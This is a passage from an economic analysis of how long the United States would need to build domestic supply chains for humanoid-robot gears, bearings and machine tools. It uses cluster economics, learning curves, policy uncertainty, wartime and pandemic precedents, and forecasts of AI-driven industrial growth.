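With all three, the bearing maker also has to wait for American grinders, and its bearings aren't approved until month 60. The gear maker then needs another two years for qualification and ramp-up. The separate delays of 12, 18 and 22 months add up to 52, but together they add only 30 months because the plants are built at the same time.

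Seven years is close to a worst case. The United States already has companies that make alloy steel and bearings, and some could adapt an existing line. The gear maker could also qualify its gears with imported steel and bearings, reach full volume in month 54, and switch to American ones as they became available. It would have to repeat some testing, but its customers would have gears in the meantime. Ukraine's drone makers replaced Chinese parts in much the same way.

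### Machine tools

Grinders are the hardest of the three to replace because few companies make them. The blogger moodywriter13 names five Western makers of precision gear-cutting and grinding machines (Reishauer, Kapp Niles, Liebherr, Gleason and Klingelnberg), and also quotes a warning in a 2025 Bank of America report that a shortage of such machines could hold back production of robot gears and roller screws.

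Michelle Sun calculates that US machine tool output would have to rise by 63 per cent to replace net imports, and by 83 per cent to replace every imported machine. In 2025 the United States produced $7.0 billion worth of machine tools, exported $1.4 billion and imported $5.8 billion, which left $11.4 billion for its own factories.

German figures are broadly similar. VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Germany's machine tool builders, puts American production at €6.2 billion, use at €10.2 billion and imports at €5.5 billion. On those figures, output would have to rise by 65 to 89 per cent. The production figures may come from the same American survey as Sun's, so the trade figures are the better check. Imports made up 54 per cent of American use in VDW's data and 51 per cent in Sun's.

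Both calculations assume that demand stays flat, but American orders for machine tools rose 45 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Sun expects the United States to use an average of $12.7 billion to $15.4 billion of machine tools a year from 2026 to 2030. To make all of these machines itself, it would have to raise output by 81 to 120 per cent. Makers of aircraft, gas turbines, munitions and ships account for much of the new demand, so robot gear makers have to compete with them for machines. Sun finds that shortages of skilled people, castings and imported components limit how fast American machine-tool makers can expand.

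A robot industry doesn't need to replace all of these imports. In 2025, grinders accounted for $0.44 billion of them and gear-making, broaching and sawing machines for another $0.25 billion, together only 12 per cent of the total. Dependence is also growing fastest in these categories. In the first nine months of 2026, imports rose 29.5 per cent for grinders and 76.7 per cent for gear machines, compared with 9.6 per cent for machine tools as a whole. Sun found no confirmed American volume producer of precision grinders, small-tooth gear grinders or the heaviest forging presses.

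The Body Problem reaches the opposite conclusion about grinders. Using figures from the data aggregator IndexBox, it puts American production at roughly $1.1 billion in 2024 and imports at only about $140 million. But the average imported machine in that data cost about $608, and 99 per cent of the units were simple sharpening machines without computer control. Because the category mixes workshop sharpeners with million-euro gear grinders, the figures don't show whether the United States makes gear grinders. Sun's finding is more relevant to robots, although Sun's failure to confirm a producer doesn't prove that none exists.

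The most likely American producer is Gleason, of Rochester, New York, which has plants in several countries. Gleason's *Milestones in Gear Technology* traces the company's knowledge of threaded-wheel grinding, a fast method of finishing gear teeth, to its purchase of the German company Hurth in 1995. An American company therefore owns some of the necessary technology, wherever it builds the machines. Gleason could expand production in the United States much sooner than a newcomer could learn to make the machines.

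A country can take more than a decade to reduce its dependence on foreign machine tools. VDW reports that China's imports fell from €10.6 billion in 2012 to €4.7 billion in 2025, the year it overtook Germany as the largest exporter. China had the world's largest market and strong state support. Part of the fall in imports came from weaker demand after a peak in 2011, and some of the exports came from Japanese, German and Swiss companies' plants in China.

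For the next few years, buying from allies is much quicker. German output of metal-cutting machines fell 11 per cent in 2025, which suggests many builders have room for more orders, though specialist makers of gear grinders may be busier.

Gear makers may also need fewer grinders. The German car parts supplier Schaeffler presses strain-wave gears into shape instead of cutting them. The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026) gives the company's estimates that key manufacturing steps take seconds instead of minutes and that costs fall by more than 25 per cent. Schaeffler has supplied over two million such gears in the past ten years, drawing on its work for the car industry, and has finished testing the version for humanoids. It will start production in Germany and expand to other regions later. If the gears last as long as ground ones,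 an American plant could avoid much of the wait for grinders, though it would still need presses and dies to shape the steel.

### Machinists and toolmakers

Tool and die makers make those dies, along with the fixtures that hold a part while a machine cuts it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, in an edition from around 2012, says they need four or five years of instruction and practice. Setting up the whole gear plant on a new site takes about as long. A company that trained its toolmakers from scratch would have to start the day it decided to build, so most companies will have to hire experienced ones or bring them from abroad.

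The pay is modest for so much training. In May 2024 the median was $63,180 a year for tool and die makers and $56,150 for machinists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Metal and plastic machine workers, who need about a year of training, had a median of $46,800.

The bureau expected employment of machinists and toolmakers to fall 2 per cent between 2024 and 2034. CareerFitter's *Machinist or Tool and Die Maker* cites a newer projection that machinists' jobs will grow 1 per cent by 2035. Both projections estimate how many workers employers will want, without accounting for a large return of precision manufacturing. They don't measure how many people could learn the work.

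One gear plant wouldn't strain the national supply of workers. The bureau expects about 34,200 openings a year in these occupations, nearly all to replace people who leave, while Harmonic Drive's American company has 145 employees. Finding a few dozen experienced gear grinders near one town is harder, and if gear, bearing and machine tool plants were all built at once, they would compete for the same people.

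### When the same machines give different results

Even experienced machinists can't run an unfamiliar process straight away, because much of the knowledge it requires is tacit. A Harmonic Drive executive told JAXA that the company makes its spacecraft gears by hand on a regular production line, machining and measuring them repeatedly. Buying the same machines would not give another company that skill.

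Shedletsky, who spent nearly six years as an engineer at Apple, writes in *7 Problems Manufacturers Must Solve To Move Their Supply Chains* that a few senior people can teach a new factory how to build a product, but only over one or two product cycles. For a phone, that means a year or two. The new factory needs this teaching even if the same contractor owns both plants, because the local team has different experience.

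By TSMC's account, its Arizona fab soon matched Taiwanese yields, but it was running a familiar process with many experienced staff from Taiwan.

An American artillery shell factory had a much worse start. In November 2022, the US Army hired General Dynamics to make 155-millimetre shell bodies in Mesquite, Texas, on a production line from the Turkish company Repkon. The factory opened 18 months later, in May 2024, but by July 2026 it had not made any parts that met the contract's specifications, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026), which cites the Pentagon's inspector general.

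ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government to find out what went wrong. Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made of a different steel. It had said that other countries were using its machines successfully, but it wouldn't let the Americans inspect those plants. In Texas, its technicians refused to answer most questions about the main forming machines or share passwords for important equipment. Workers took turns hitting the presses with a sledgehammer to keep them running. General Dynamics called ProPublica's account misleading but didn't say which parts were wrong.

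The Texas plant is an imperfect test of tacit knowledge, because the shell and the steel had changed and nobody outside Repkon had verified how well the machines worked elsewhere. But General Dynamics already made the bodies of these shells in Pennsylvania by an older method that its workers understood. It chose the Turkish line partly because the machines were available sooner. Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (June 2026) reported that the company would end the partnership and pay for the restart itself.

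The gear plant on a new site has its machines in place by month 30 and should reach full volume in month 54. If its engineers struggled after month 30 for as long as those in Texas had by July 2026, the plant would still have nothing to sell in month 56.

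## Why suppliers and their customers wait for one another

The seven-year estimate for gears made with American steel, bearings and grinders assumed that all the companies would start on the same day, but each company chooses when to start. A grinder maker wants orders from gear makers before it expands, a gear maker wants orders from robot makers, and a robot maker can keep buying gears from Asia in the meantime. Any months they spend waiting for one another come on top of the construction time.

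### What a supplier gains from its neighbours

Suppliers also have good reasons to stay where their customers and competitors already are. *Principles of Economics*, published by the English economist Alfred Marshall in 1890, gave three. Know-how spreads among neighbours until the secrets of a trade are "as it were in the air". Specialist firms can keep expensive machines busy by doing one step of the work for many manufacturers. Skilled workers gather where many employers want them, while the owner of an isolated factory may struggle to fill a specialised job.

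Suppose a gear grinder costs its owner $400,000 a year and can finish 40,000 gears in that time. If it runs at capacity, it adds $10 to the cost of each gear. In a workshop whose only customer wants 8,000 gears a year, the grinder adds $50 to each, even if the machine and its operators are just as good.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography* (2008), Paul Krugman uses a simple rule to explain why a company might not follow its customers abroad. A company that sells in two countries can supply both from one plant or open a second in the smaller market. The second plant adds a fixed cost F but saves the transport cost τ on each of the S* units sold there, so it is worth building only if τS* exceeds F.

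Suppose an American plant would cost an Asian gear maker an extra $10 million a year, and freight and tariffs add $40 to the cost of each gear it ships to the United States. The plant would save money only if the company sold more than 250,000 gears a year in the United States, enough for about 9,000 robots with 28 gears each. If a higher tariff raised the added cost to $100 a gear, the threshold would fall to about 3,600 robots a year, which is still more than all the humanoid makers outside China combined were building in early 2026.

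The rule also explains why a cluster can sustain itself. Suppose two countries each buy 500,000 gears a year, and 60 per cent of that demand comes from robot makers that could move. If those robot makers all settle in one country, demand in the other falls to 200,000 gears. A plant there would save $8 million in transport but have a fixed cost of $10 million, so nobody builds it. If the robot makers had stayed evenly spread, a plant in either country would have saved $20 million, and both countries would have had one. Krugman concludes that historical accident can decide which place gets the industry.

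Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, measured how a large new plant affects the productivity of existing factories nearby. Companies tend to build in places that are already doing well, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of a new plant from the effect of whatever attracted it. The economists therefore used articles in a corporate property magazine to identify the American county the company chose for each plant and the one or two that narrowly lost. Factories in both groups of counties had followed similar productivity trends for the previous seven years. Five years after the new plant opened, existing factories in the winning counties were producing 12 per cent more from the same inputs than those in the losing counties.

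The gain was larger for factories that shared workers or technology with the new plant. There was little evidence that buying from or selling to the plant made a difference, which is surprising because people often attribute clusters to the closeness of suppliers. Wages also rose, so profits increased by less than productivity. The results varied widely, and some counties ended up worse off.

A 12 per cent gain in productivity lowers unit costs by about 11 per cent, far too little to explain why an Optimus without Chinese parts costs nearly three times as much. But the study measured the effect of one plant, and a district like Shenzhen has many. The finding about workers suggests that a new American gear district would depend more on finding machinists and toolmakers than on having every supplier nearby.

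Clusters slowed the move out of China after the 2018 tariffs. Rhodium Group reports that industries whose suppliers are close together were less likely to leave. China remained the largest supplier of LED lamps to the United States despite a 25 per cent tariff, because of its electronics clusters and the scale of its factories. Krugman suspects, however, that such forces are weaker than they used to be. Regional specialisation in American manufacturing peaked between the world wars and has since fallen a great deal.

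### Who commits first

A new cluster needs both suppliers and customers. Krugman (1998) describes how each attracts the other. A large local market draws in manufacturers and supports local parts makers, which lower the manufacturers' costs. In a country with few of either, the shortage of each keeps the other away.

The table shows the problem as a game between an American gear supplier and a robot maker. The supplier decides whether to build a plant, and the robot maker decides whether to design its next robot around the American gear. The figures are invented and show gains and losses, in millions of dollars, compared with carrying on as before.

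| | Robot maker commits | Robot maker keeps importing |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier builds** | supplier +10, robot maker +5 | supplier −20, robot maker 0 |
| **Supplier waits** | supplier 0, robot maker −10 | both 0 |

Both companies gain if both act. But a supplier that builds alone has an idle plant, and a robot maker that commits alone has designed a robot around a gear that nobody makes. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both act and one in which both wait. In either outcome, neither company can do better by changing its decision alone.

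Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If the supplier thinks the robot maker will commit with probability p, the supplier's average gain from building is 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. The robot maker's threshold is the same. Confidence is harder to justify when more suppliers are involved. If a robot needs new American sources for four parts, and each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of building, the chance that all four will be ready is only 41 per cent (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). In practice the robot maker could import whichever part was missing, so one hesitant supplier wouldn't stop the project.

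McKinsey describes the same deadlock in the real market for humanoid parts, including outside the United States. Orders are too small for suppliers to invest in dedicated production lines, but without those lines robots stay too expensive to sell in large numbers. Robot makers can't break the deadlock by committing to buy parts, because they don't know how many robots they will sell or what the next design will need. McKinsey expects suppliers to invest on a large scale once they can predict orders several years ahead, designs are stable, and parts from different makers fit together in standard ways. None of these conditions is fully met yet.

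The remedy that economists call a "big push" is to get many companies to invest at once. In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny worked out mathematically when it would succeed. In one version of their model, a modern factory needs a large market to cover its fixed costs and has to pay higher wages than traditional employers. If only one factory is built, its workers spend most of their wages on other industries' goods, and the factory loses money. If every industry builds at the same time, the workers buy one another's products and all the factories can be profitable. Robot suppliers depend more on one another's orders than on their workers' spending, but the same reasoning applies. A government could sign up gear, bearing, motor and robot makers together, so that none of them has to invest first.

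Later research casts doubt on how common such traps are. *Big Push in Distorted Economies* (Buera, Hopenhayn and colleagues, 2020) models companies that gain more from a new technology as others adopt it. In a summary of this work, which draws on American and Indian data, Hopenhayn (2023) concludes that small distortions can do great damage even when an economy has only one stable outcome. Two stable outcomes are possible only in highly distorted economies.

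The difference affects how long support has to last. If American gear making has two stable outcomes, a temporary programme could move it from one to the other, and the industry would then survive on its own. If it has only one, the industry would shrink again when the money stopped. The research is about whole economies, so it doesn't rule out a deadlock in a small industry such as robot gears. But the game in the table has two stable outcomes only because I assumed that the robot maker gains from buying American gears once a plant exists. If American gears remained much more expensive than Chinese ones, "both wait" would be the only stable outcome.

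### Starting five doublings behind

Even with a plant and a customer, a new supplier has less experience than its Chinese competitors. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, because workers make fewer mistakes and engineers find faster methods and cheaper designs. This pattern is called the learning curve. If each doubling cuts unit cost by a fraction r, a company d doublings behind the leader has (1 − r)^−d times the leader's unit cost.

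| Fall in cost per doubling | One doubling behind | Three behind | Five behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.37 times | 1.69 times |
| 15% | 1.18 times | 1.63 times | 2.25 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 3.05 times |

Five doublings mean that the leader has made 32 times as many units. The current gap in humanoids is similar, with Chinese companies shipping at least 30 times as many as everyone else in the first half of 2026. This comparison is rough, because six months of shipments aren't cumulative output and no single company has all of China's experience. The 15 per cent rate is an assumption, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

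The newcomer narrows the cost gap only if its cumulative output doubles more often than the leader's. If both companies double their cumulative output every year, both companies' costs fall, but the newcomer's stay 2.25 times the leader's. If the newcomer doubles every year and the leader every two years, the newcomer gains half a doubling a year and needs ten years to catch up. After six years, it would still be two doublings behind, with costs 38 per cent higher than the leader's.

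Paying for the learning may be cheaper than the ratio suggests. Suppose an actuator costs the leader $710 to make and the newcomer $1,600, and the newcomer has made 28,000 of them, enough for 1,000 robots. If the newcomer sold every actuator at $710 until its own cost fell to that level, it would lose about $156 million, well under half of what the Defense Department spent on MP's shares. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the leader's cost stays fixed and that somebody will buy another 868,000 actuators. If four American companies each had to learn separately, the total losses and the orders needed would both be four times as large.

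A newcomer can also avoid some of the learning. An established maker that opens an American plant brings most of its experience with it, as TSMC did in Arizona. A licence can provide some of that experience, and a new process can make some of the leader's experience irrelevant. If Schaeffler's pressed gears last as long as ground ones, years of experience in grinding will be worth less.

### When it pays to wait

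Tariffs can make up for a newcomer's higher costs, but only while they last. Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns 12 a year for 15 years if a tariff stays in place, but only 2 a year without it. At 8 per cent interest, an income of 1 a year for 15 years is worth 8.56 today, of which the first four years account for 3.31 and the rest for 5.25. The plant's value after subtracting its cost is therefore:

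- if the tariff lasts: 12 × 8.56 − 100 ≈ 3
- if the government repeals it after four years: 12 × 3.31 + 2 × 5.25 − 100 ≈ −50

If the tariff is as likely to be repealed as to survive, the plant loses about 24 on average. A 6 per cent chance of repeal would be enough to make it a bad investment. The company does better to wait four years and build only if the tariff survives. Waiting is worth about 1 today if the plant would still have 15 years of sales ahead of it.

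Waiting can be the better choice even when building now would be profitable. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now earns $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has a 50 per cent chance of owning a factory worth $850 more than it cost. That chance is worth $386 today, $86 more than building now, because the company avoids building a factory if the price falls. Building now would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642.

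The usual business-school rule, to invest whenever the expected income exceeds the cost, ignores the value of being able to wait. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) briefly introduces the alternative, in which a company treats the chance to invest as something valuable that it gives up by investing. This applies only if the company can't get its money back and can delay without losing the opportunity. A gear plant largely meets the first condition, since its building might suit another manufacturer but its grinders are useful mainly to other gear makers. It may not meet the second if the American market has room for only one such plant and a competitor could build first.

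Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, calculated how much extra return a company needs if the government might reverse a policy. The extra return equals the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the cost of entering and leaving the business, as a share of the investment. If that cost is three-quarters of the investment, the company needs an extra 7.5 percentage points of return a year when the yearly chance of reversal is 10 per cent, and 15 when it is 20 per cent.

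Rodrik also found that doubts about whether a policy will last can end it. If companies expect a tariff to be temporary, they won't build factories that depend on it, and few owners or workers will then have a reason to defend it. But companies that have already paid for a factory may keep it after the policy ends. LG and Samsung kept their American washing machine plants open after the tariff expired.

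There is some evidence that uncertainty about trade policy reduces investment. In *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019) counted how often American companies mentioned such uncertainty in calls with investors. Companies whose mentions increased more invested less over the following year. The paper estimated that this reduced investment in 2018 by about 1 per cent, while a separate estimate based on newspaper articles and tariff data gave 1 to 2 per cent. The effect on factories was probably larger than average, because close to 30 per cent of companies making durable goods had mentioned trade policy uncertainty by the end of 2018, far more than in most industries.

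The tariff changes of 2025 were much larger. The Richmond Fed's *Record Concern about Tariffs Expected to Increase Costs and Prices* (2025) reports a survey in which more than four in ten finance chiefs said they had postponed, reduced or cancelled investments because of trade concerns in the first half of the year. Cyprus Mail's *US CFO optimism rises as tariff uncertainty eases, Fed survey shows* (2025) reports that by the third quarter the government had settled many of the rates and optimism had improved. The Richmond Fed (2025) found that almost a quarter of companies still planned to cut that year's capital spending because of tariffs. These answers don't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the tariffs' cost, which also made imported machines more expensive.

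Companies may still make the investments they postpone. Stokey (2016), in *Wait and See*, shows that companies should hold back while a tax rate is undecided and then carry out the delayed projects in a burst. But that burst depends on the policy staying settled, and the Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs only a few months after the autumn survey.

### What a guarantee changes

A purchase guarantee addresses both the deadlock and the fear of repeal. In the game between the gear supplier and the robot maker, suppose the government promises to cover the supplier's $20 million loss if the robot maker doesn't buy. The supplier can then build safely. Once the robot maker sees the plant going up, it does better to commit, so the government never has to pay.

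The guarantee is free only if the robot maker gains from buying the American gear. If the gear costs more than a Chinese one, somebody has to pay the difference for as long as it lasts. The price floor for MP Materials' rare-earth oxide works this way.

A grant of 24 at the start would raise the tariff-dependent plant's average value to zero. The government could instead promise to replace the 10 a year that the company would lose after a repeal. That would cost roughly the same, about 26 on average, but the plant would be worth 3 whatever happened to the tariff, so the company would learn nothing useful by waiting. The government would also have a reason to keep the tariff, since repealing it would trigger the payments. Pindyck similarly argues that stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives when a government wants to encourage investment.

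Purchase guarantees are risky while robot designs are still changing. If the government promised to buy strain-wave gears for ten years and robot makers switched to simpler gearboxes, as Unitree has, the government would be paying for gears they no longer needed. Magnets and bearings are safer to guarantee because cars and other machines use them too.

### Moving together, or starting afresh

Clusters can also move quickly if the companies go together. Taiwan's notebook makers took about four years to move to China, where many of their suppliers were already there. Marshall describes much older cases, in which English kings invited groups of Flemish craftsmen to settle and teach their trades. The newcomers taught the English to weave woollen cloth, but for a long time England still sent the cloth to the Netherlands for finishing and dyeing. Some of the harder steps in making notebooks and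 phones also stayed behind when other work moved.

Robot makers may not need to move an existing cluster of suppliers. Because nobody yet makes standard humanoid actuators in large volumes, some of the supply chain will be new wherever it is built. McKinsey describes a large car parts supplier that had no humanoid business and became an important actuator supplier in less than two years. The supplier signed agreements with three robot makers in five months, without waiting for the market to settle. Bosch and the Canadian parts maker Magna have also formed partnerships with humanoid companies.

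This reduces China's lead without removing it. Suppose a newcomer is five doublings behind the leader on half of an actuator's cost, such as the motor and its electronics, and level on the other half. Its actuator would cost about 1.63 times as much as the leader's, compared with 2.25 times if it were behind on the whole actuator. Electric cars gave China little head start in force and touch sensors. McKinsey finds no widely adopted design for these sensors, and many of the leading touch sensors come from start-ups.

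## Whether AI or an emergency programme could shorten the time

The estimate of four and a half years for a gear plant on a new site assumes normal waits for permits and machines, and engineers who work much as they do today. A government that treated robot parts as an emergency could speed up permits and machine orders, and AI could do some of the engineering. Several industries have grown very quickly under pressure, but they started with more than American makers of robot parts have now.

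### American aircraft from 1940 to 1944

American factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940, 19,445 in 1941, 47,675 in 1942, 85,433 in 1943 and 95,272 in 1944, according to the official tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*. Output rose sixteenfold in four years, doubling about once a year on average. The aircraft also got much bigger. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US air force's official history, says output by weight rose 45 times, which means it doubled about every nine months.

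The expansion had begun before 1940. Britain and France had been placing large orders since 1938 and had paid for some of the new factory space. Nearly every aircraft type the United States built in large numbers was already in design by mid-1940. Even with this head start, the factories took until 1943 to deliver the 50,000 aircraft a year that President Roosevelt had called for in May 1940.

The government paid for most of the new plants and bought what they made, so aircraft makers didn't have to worry about finding customers. Many small companies still preferred to keep making civilian goods in 1940 and much of 1941, often for the car industry. They became willing subcontractors only as materials ran short and the government cut civilian production. A peacetime programme could order robot parts, but it could hardly stop a bearing maker from supplying cars.

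Airframe plants found workers surprisingly easily. They had 59,000 employees in January 1940 and 936,000 in November 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944). Most recruits had never built an aircraft, so manufacturers divided the work into simple steps and bought more specialised tools. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labour needed to build one B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours to 18,600 in a year.

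Managers and engineers were harder to find. According to a study cited in the air force history, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion. Experience in another industry helped less than people had hoped. Ford set up a complete assembly line for bombers at Willow Run in Michigan, but started production later than most aircraft companies and needed a lot of their help.

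Constant design changes were another difficulty, as they are for humanoids now. The air force let factories keep building a standard model and altered the finished aircraft at separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. This was expensive, but it kept the assembly lines moving. Robot makers might do something similar by agreeing on a standard actuator for two or three years and improving the software and hands in the meantime.

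The biggest difference is that American aircraft makers in 1940 could draw on the world's largest car industry, with its own toolmakers, machine builders and parts suppliers. A crash programme for robot gears today would have to order many of its grinding machines from Germany and Japan.

### Masks in 2020

China made about half of the world's face masks before the pandemic. It raised output from 20 million a day in January 2020 to 116 million a day at the end of February and possibly 200 million a day one month later, according to the OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak*. Companies did this mostly by converting production lines they already had. Foxconn and a maker of baby goods were among those that reached more than a million masks a day.

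Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units* (2020) reported that only 1.66 million of the 116 million masks were N95-rated medical masks, the highest grade, which filter out at least 95 per cent of fine particles. Sewing and welding a mask is simple, but the filter needs a special fabric, and few companies owned the heavy machinery to make it.

American output of N95 masks grew more slowly. *From Scarcity to Abundance* (Joskow, 2022) reports that 3M, the largest manufacturer, increased its output from 26 million a month in January 2020 to over 95 million by the following winter. New producers had to wait months for machines to make the filter fabric, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Has the U.S. Learned Anything?*, though the coalition lobbies for protection from imports.

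Joskow finds that hospitals got extra supplies soonest because regulators relaxed the rules, letting them use masks meant for industrial workers and masks that only foreign authorities had approved. Counterfeits came in too. Robot makers could take a similar risk by accepting gears after a shorter endurance test.

American mask production fell by more than 90 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and about 70 per cent of the start-ups closed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *N95, surgical mask production drops 90% in 2 years*. The government had given companies $1.5 billion to build factories for protective equipment, but hospitals went back to cheaper foreign suppliers, many because of contracts signed before the pandemic. Emergency money can likewise create a gear industry without making it competitive.

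### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

Tesla agreed with Shanghai in July 2018 to build a car factory there and began construction on 7 January 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019) reports that employees received the first 15 cars 357 days after construction began. The whole project took about 17 months from agreement to first units, only four months less than LG's washing machine plant in Tennessee.

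Tesla was already making the same car in California. Greg Smyth, who worked on the Shanghai factory's supply chain, recalls in Movers & Makers' podcast *Manufacturing Investment Strategy 2025* (2025) that Tesla also arrived when China's electric car market was slow, so suppliers were eager for its orders. On the same podcast, Patrick McGee says that Shanghai's mayor offered land subsidies and asked Tesla to halve its planned building time of 24 months. An American state could help by clearing land and permits in advance, but it couldn't supply hundreds of experienced parts makers looking for work.

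### What AI already does in factories

AI should help most with the shortage of people who can plan and engineer production, the same shortage that limited the aircraft programme. It has already changed software engineering. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

Machine programming is the clearest example in factories. Before a computer-controlled machine can cut a new part, somebody has to choose the tools, the order of the cuts and the speeds. At MSP, a maker of aircraft parts, this takes from an hour and a half to a full day per part, according to Fortune (2025). The software company CloudNC wrote in Fortune (2026) that its AI was speeding up this work in hundreds of American factories. CloudNC is promoting its own product and doesn't say how much time it saves, but so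 many factories probably wouldn't use it if it didn't work.

A large gear plant would gain little from this, because it writes a program once and then cuts hundreds of thousands of identical gears. Toolmakers, who make dies and fixtures one at a time, would gain much more, as would companies that build prototypes or special machines. Experienced people in these trades are scarce, so a tool that lets each of them do more is worth having.

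The American company Hadrian has gone further by building its factories around its own AI software. In July 2025 it announced a $200 million plant in Arizona with a target date of January 2026, according to American Machinist's *Lockheed Plans Factory-of-the-Future*. IMPO's *Hadrian Opens AI-Powered Manufacturing Facility in Arizona* reports that the plant was already making aerospace and defence components when it opened in January. That timing fits Hadrian's claim that it can start new production in under six months.

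Six months is far quicker than the average American factory project. Software could not have constructed the building, so Hadrian probably found an existing one and ordered its machines early. Hadrian also makes a wide range of machined parts, and the machines for that are easier to buy than precision gear grinders. The Arizona plant is good evidence that a well-prepared company can reach its first-unit date very quickly. The time it takes to reach full output will be better evidence of how much the software helps.

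### Which steps would get shorter

AI can draft permit applications, plan the layout of a plant, and guide new operators through a headset. It can inspect parts with cameras and search machine data for the cause of a fault. Robots can load machines and move parts at night. They should also become quicker to set up. In *Why Robots are Coming*, the roboticist Ryan Julian told Schneider about the hope that a robot could learn a new job with a week to a month of collected data.

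Physical tests are harder to shorten. The roboticist Sergey Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a simulation lets an AI system rehearse and compare options but doesn't teach it anything new about the world. An established gear maker could train a model on its old test results and use it to predict wear from the first few weeks of a new test. A newcomer has no such records and would have to run the full 11-month test, even with better software.

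The table applies this to the strain-wave gear plant on a new site. The shorter times are assumptions. In the emergency case, the government approves the site in advance, pays for round-the-clock construction and moves gear makers to the front of the queue for machines. Customers also accept a six-month test.

| Step | Ordinary | With AI | Emergency programme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 6 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
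| Construction | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Machine delivery | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Operator training | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Installation | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Qualification | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Ramp-up | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| **Time to full volume** | **54** | **45** | **36** | **28** |

AI saves nine months here and the emergency programme saves 18. All of AI's saving comes after the machines arrive, mostly from a faster ramp-up. Quicker permits and training don't shorten the total in the AI case, because the plant still has to wait for its grinders.

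Machine delivery is the least certain entry in the emergency column. The US government can make American machine builders prioritize orders for robot gear production, but it can't make German builders do so. Unless the builders expand, delivering a grinder early to a gear plant will delay delivery of one to an aircraft or turbine maker.

Mines would benefit least. AI can help geologists find ore and engineers design a refinery, but much of the eight years a typical mine takes is spent on permits, construction and local objections. Stockpiles, and magnets made without heavy rare earths, would help sooner.

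Niko Ciminelli, the SemiAnalysis adviser, favours a programme of this kind and told Schneider that the United States needs special economic zones with quick permits and low taxes, and trade agreements that draw on the strengths of Japan, Australia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Reyk Knuhtsen added that venture capitalists rarely fund machine shops, because the returns are lower than in software, so the government would probably have to push for such investment.

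### When robots build robots

All of this assumes that AI remains a tool for human engineers and workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, think it could change industry far more. They describe an "industrial explosion" in three stages. In the first, AI does all the planning and people carry out its instructions, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the manual work and build more robots and factories, and their number doubles roughly once a year. In the third, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

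Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar yearly figure from official statistics. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast such an economy could grow at most if it didn't need human workers.

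If $100 worth of machines and buildings can produce another $100 worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the stock doubles every year. If half of that output goes to people instead, the stock grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months. Binder gives the same figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today's economy can't grow like this because it would have nobody to run the extra factories. Even after allowing for construction time, Binder gets a doubling time well under two years.

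This calculation depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current systems were not close to AGI and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. AI has continued to improve quickly, so 2030 is a serious possibility. But a gear plant started now on the ordinary timetable would reach full volume in mid-2031, so a company that waited for AGI to build its plant might save little time even if AGI came in 2030.

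Growth would also be slowest at the beginning, when robot production would be moving out of China. Binder expects the economy's total production to take several years to double, because it starts with few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build more. The tables also group products too broadly to show whether an American company makes a particular kind of gear grinder, so they can hide a shortage of a necessary machine in an economy that has plenty of machinery on average.

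### How many robots it would take

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems could maintain and expand their own factories, mines and power plants without people. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI testing organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra thinks one of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but perhaps only thousands of human ones. Lee thinks it would need far more people, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site even if machines do 99 per cent of the work.

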